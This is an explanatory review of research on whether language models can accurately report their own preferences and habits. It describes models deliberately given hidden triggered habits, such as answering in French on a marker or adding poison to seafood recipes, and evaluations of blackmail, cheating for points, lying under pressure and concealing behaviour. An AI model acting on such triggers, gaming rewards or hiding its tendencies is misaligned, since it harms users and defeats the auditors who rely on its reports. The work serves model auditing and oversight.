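Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report exact preferences rather than a vague description such as "bold". They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser. The weights never appeared in the training data, and the models could not guess them from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

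After training, the researchers had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50. The same models without the extra training served as outsiders, and their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01.

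This is good evidence that the models' reports depended on what they had learned, but a correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the choosers. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

The same training improved reports about preferences the models already had, raising the correlations from 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.71 and 0.70. These results are harder to interpret because the weights were not randomly assigned. A model that prefers quiet flats, as most people do, can report that preference correctly by describing what most people want.

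A model can also act on a preference long before it can report it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B and tested the model at several points during training. At an early point, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights but at only 0.25 with its reports. Later the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained it to report anything. A test that relied on self-reports at the earlier point would have largely missed preferences that already guided the model's choices. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report accurately.

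These experiments do not show that the models observe their own workings as they decide. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in this strong sense requires both that the report depend on something inside the model that the input does not reveal, and that the model represent its own internal state as such, instead of just being affected by it.

Singh and colleagues found that some apparent successes failed to meet these conditions. In one earlier study, models had learned to predict labels that the experimenters had calculated from the models' own internal activity. A simple classifier that received only the words of the input predicted the labels at least as well, so the task did not require access to that activity. In another study, models had detected when experimenters tampered with their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials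 in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four models often wrongly reported tampering in these trials. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

The preferences that Plunkett and colleagues instilled pass the outsider test, but the models might have stored facts about how Macbeth chooses and looked them up. Accurate stored facts are enough to predict what a model will do. However, they could become outdated if further training changed the model's choices but not the stored facts.

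### Helping a model to describe a hidden habit

Some habits appear only in rare conditions, and models usually don't report them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, gave versions of Qwen3-14B seven such habits. One version answered in French whenever the prompt contained a rare marker, and another slipped poison into seafood recipes. When someone asks a model in general terms about its behaviour, it tends to reply that it is helpful and harmless. The researchers tried to overcome this in four steps:

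1. Record the model's internal activity just before it answers prompts from its extra training, and again before it answers ordinary prompts.
2. Treat the average difference as the direction in its activity that represents the habit.
3. Train a small add-on that keeps this direction active while the model completes sentences such as "One thing a user might find unusual is that".
4. Penalise the add-on if it starts to make the model act out the habit, for example by answering in French, instead of describing it.

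They then asked each model 100 general questions about its behaviour, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the habit. The average success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an earlier method that trains one add-on for use on many models. In 29% of all answers, the model described a habit it did not have, compared with 59% for the earlier method. These averages include an eighth model with no hidden habit. An auditor who doesn't already know the habit would still have to separate the true reports from many false ones.

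The add-on needs the data from the model's extra training, so the reports might only have summarised that data. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the procedure with the same data at five points while a model was learning the French habit. The success rate was at most 0.08 before the model had properly acquired the habit and above 0.50 afterwards, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

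Some reports also went beyond the data. A model trained only to give false answers to trivia questions also gave false answers to other questions, and most of its reports described a general tendency to say false things. However, independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports the automatic judge had classed as describing a general tendency.

These reports also differ from ordinary answers as evidence, because the researchers located the habit in the model's activity and trained the model to keep it active while answering. This shows that a model can contain information about its habit and put it into words, but not that it will do so when someone simply asks.

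### Whether models can predict their ordinary behaviour

Experimenters deliberately instilled all of these habits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-reports about behaviour that nobody had specially instilled. They used nine evaluations, on topics such as discrimination, cheating for points, lying under pressure and blackmail. They list 12 models from six companies, although three of these (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) appear twice, with and without reasoning.

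The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often each model behaved in a certain way in each one. In one evaluation, a model answered an exam question correctly and the user then insisted on a different answer. The conditions were school and university subjects, and the behaviour was giving up the correct answer. The researchers also asked the model, for each subject, how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. A good self-report would give higher numbers for the subjects in which the model gave in more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 times out of 100 for every subject.

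The table shows the average correlation between predictions and behaviour. A prediction that was the same for every condition counted as zero.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When the models had only a description of the test, their self-reports barely predicted their behaviour. Seeing the exact test items helped, but the models did just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Like the students who read the scene with the messy crib, the models predicted their own behaviour no better than an outsider could have.

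The figure of 0.35 makes the models look worse than they were because it comes from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels out some of their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, matching each model's predictions with one model's behaviour at a time. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's, so the models were hardly any better at predicting themselves than at predicting each other.

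When asked about AI agents, a model might also have answered by imagining what it would do itself, especially as the description still addressed it as "you". The researchers therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and tested the six smaller models again. With the exact items, the models' behaviour correlated at 0.37 with their predictions about themselves and at 0.38 with their predictions about a typical assistant.

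Models were also no better than Claude Sonnet 4 at predicting their own behaviour from records of it. When they were given their measured behaviour in some conditions and had to predict the rest, the correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted those models' behaviour from the same records.

Self-knowledge can help only where models differ from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam scores was specific to a model, since most models score low in the same subjects. The share was about 97% for breaking an airline's rules under customer pressure, so a model with self-knowledge should have had a large advantage there. But the airline evaluation also provides the weakest evidence. It had only seven conditions for testing predictions, and a correlation based on seven points is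 very noisy. The models also received only the opening of each conversation, so they had to predict how it would develop.

The larger models predicted their own behaviour no better than the smaller ones on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The difference was 0.02, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

### Flattering answers, and whether models hide what they know

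Models consistently made more favourable predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations in which a high rate was harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the exam questions, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend asking about AI agents in general. This reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but mostly because the errors now went in both directions instead of consistently being too low. Individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by 27 points on average, compared with 25 when models predicted their own behaviour. For example, the models' predictions about their own cheating for points were 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents were 31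 points too high.

Models might know how they behave and hide it, as people do in surveys about prejudice. The researchers tested this with a list experiment, which asks how many of the behaviours on a list a model would engage in, but not which ones. Suppose a model's answers average 2.1 for a list of four harmless behaviours, and 2.4 when the list also includes giving in to a user who is wrong. The difference implies that the model would give in about 30% of the time, without it having to report this directly. If the models had been hiding accurate knowledge, these estimates should have matched their behaviour better than their direct answers did.

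They did not, and the average correlation across six smaller models and four evaluations was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.1. The experiment used about half of all the researchers' calls for predictions, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result. But the result does not completely rule out hiding. The method protects people because nobody can tell which behaviours they counted, but a model trained to deny a behaviour may still leave it out of the count.

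Other methods of getting past the denials worked only for particular models. In an evaluation of whether models take harmful actions under pressure, every model answered that it never would. When the researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick's answers reached a correlation of 0.47 with its behaviour, but the same wording did not work on the other models.

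The exam scores give another reason to doubt that hiding is the main problem. A model has little reason to hide which subjects it finds hard, but when it predicted its scores from descriptions alone, the correlation with its actual scores was only 0.06. Other models' scores had a correlation of 0.83 with its own, so it could have done better without knowing anything about itself, by estimating how other models would score.

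### Watching the model in new scenarios

If asking a model doesn't work, researchers can instead watch what it does in similar situations. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write 25 short scenarios for each condition, based on the same description the models had received. The model under test played through each scenario twice, and another model judged whether it had shown the behaviour in question.

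This method used the most resources of any in the study, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.14 with the results of the original evaluations. Asking the model about AI agents in general had worked about as well (0.16). Other models' measured behaviour on the original evaluations was a much better predictor (0.53).

Indirect tests that rely on invented scenarios, including tests of sunk costs or honesty, can mislead because two sets of scenarios can fit the same description and still differ in details that affect the model's behaviour. The new scenarios also provoked the behaviour less often, by 11 percentage points on average. Giving GPT-5.5 the exact test items to work from did not help, and the correlation was then 0.11.

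The blackmail evaluation was an exception. When GPT-5.5 wrote new scenarios from only a description, behaviour in them predicted behaviour in the original ones with a correlation of 0.56, better than any other method. When it had the original prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. According to the researchers, it then copied surface details, such as an inbox full of emails, but not the pressure that led models to misbehave. With only a description, it focused the scenarios on the decision the model had to make.

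Predicting a model's behaviour from that of other models (0.53 on average) is not a practical alternative to testing it, because a developer has to run the evaluation on the other models and could usually run it on the model in question as well. The results also varied widely between behaviours. Other models' behaviour closely predicted cheating for points (0.89) but did not help predict breaking the airline's rules (−0.09), where the models differed most.

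The low correlation for new scenarios shows only that the predictions were poor at identifying the conditions in which a model behaves worst. They could still reveal that a model sometimes lies under pressure, which may be all that a developer needs to know.

### Why trained habits may be easier to report

The two groups of results are compatible. Models' reports of specially trained habits were more accurate than the guesses of a model without the training, but their reports of ordinary behaviour were no better than statements about AI agents in general. Researchers have tested some possible reasons for this difference, mostly on the trained habits.

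The questions differed in difficulty. A model that has learned to take risks only has to describe one broad tendency, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how their behaviour would vary between conditions. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the models that reported Macbeth's preferences had to distinguish between five attributes for each of 100 choosers. Models' predictions of the overall level of their ordinary behaviour were also generic, since the other models gave much the same numbers.

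Narrow training may also change a model in an unusually simple way. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a single fixed pattern to a model's internal activity can reproduce both a trained habit and the model's description of it. This would explain why the risk-taking model also described Lucy as risk-seeking, since the same pattern would affect everything the model wrote. An ordinary tendency, such as giving in more readily about law than about chemistry, probably comes from many parts of training and may have no such pattern, though nobody appears to have tested this. A single fixed pattern also cannot explain how a model learned and reported 500 different weights.

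Atkinson and colleagues have tested an explanation that could apply to the weights. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they suspected that it can report a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for the layers that produce descriptions to use it. By removing the effects of training layer by layer, they found that the version of Qwen3-32B that reported its preferences accurately stored them five or six layers earlier than the version that did not.

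After ordinary training, Qwen3-14B cannot report its preferences accurately. Its reports became markedly more accurate when the researchers then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. This is strong evidence that where a model stores its preferences affects how accurately it reports them, because the researchers changed where the model could store them. They also compared 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. The more accurate models used more similar parts of the network for choosing and reporting. However, the experiments covered only trained preferences, so we don't know whether models fail to report ordinary tendencies because they store them in the wrong place.

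Blandfort and Pawar offer another reason as a hypothesis. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity contains information about the reply it will give, so training can teach it to report that information. But how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations is not represented in any one of them. By contrast, the weights that guide Macbeth's choices affect every choice.

One of their experiments fits this hypothesis. They trained models to predict features of their own next reply, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across conditions rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. So learning to predict a single reply did not help the model predict its general behaviour. The researchers did not look inside the models to see whether the information was missing or unused.

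Like the trained habits, a learned principle such as honesty comes from deliberate training and should affect every conversation. But the experiments on trained habits were convincing largely because no training text described the habit. Developers often train models on text that describes the principle, so a model's report that it is honest may be only recall of that text.
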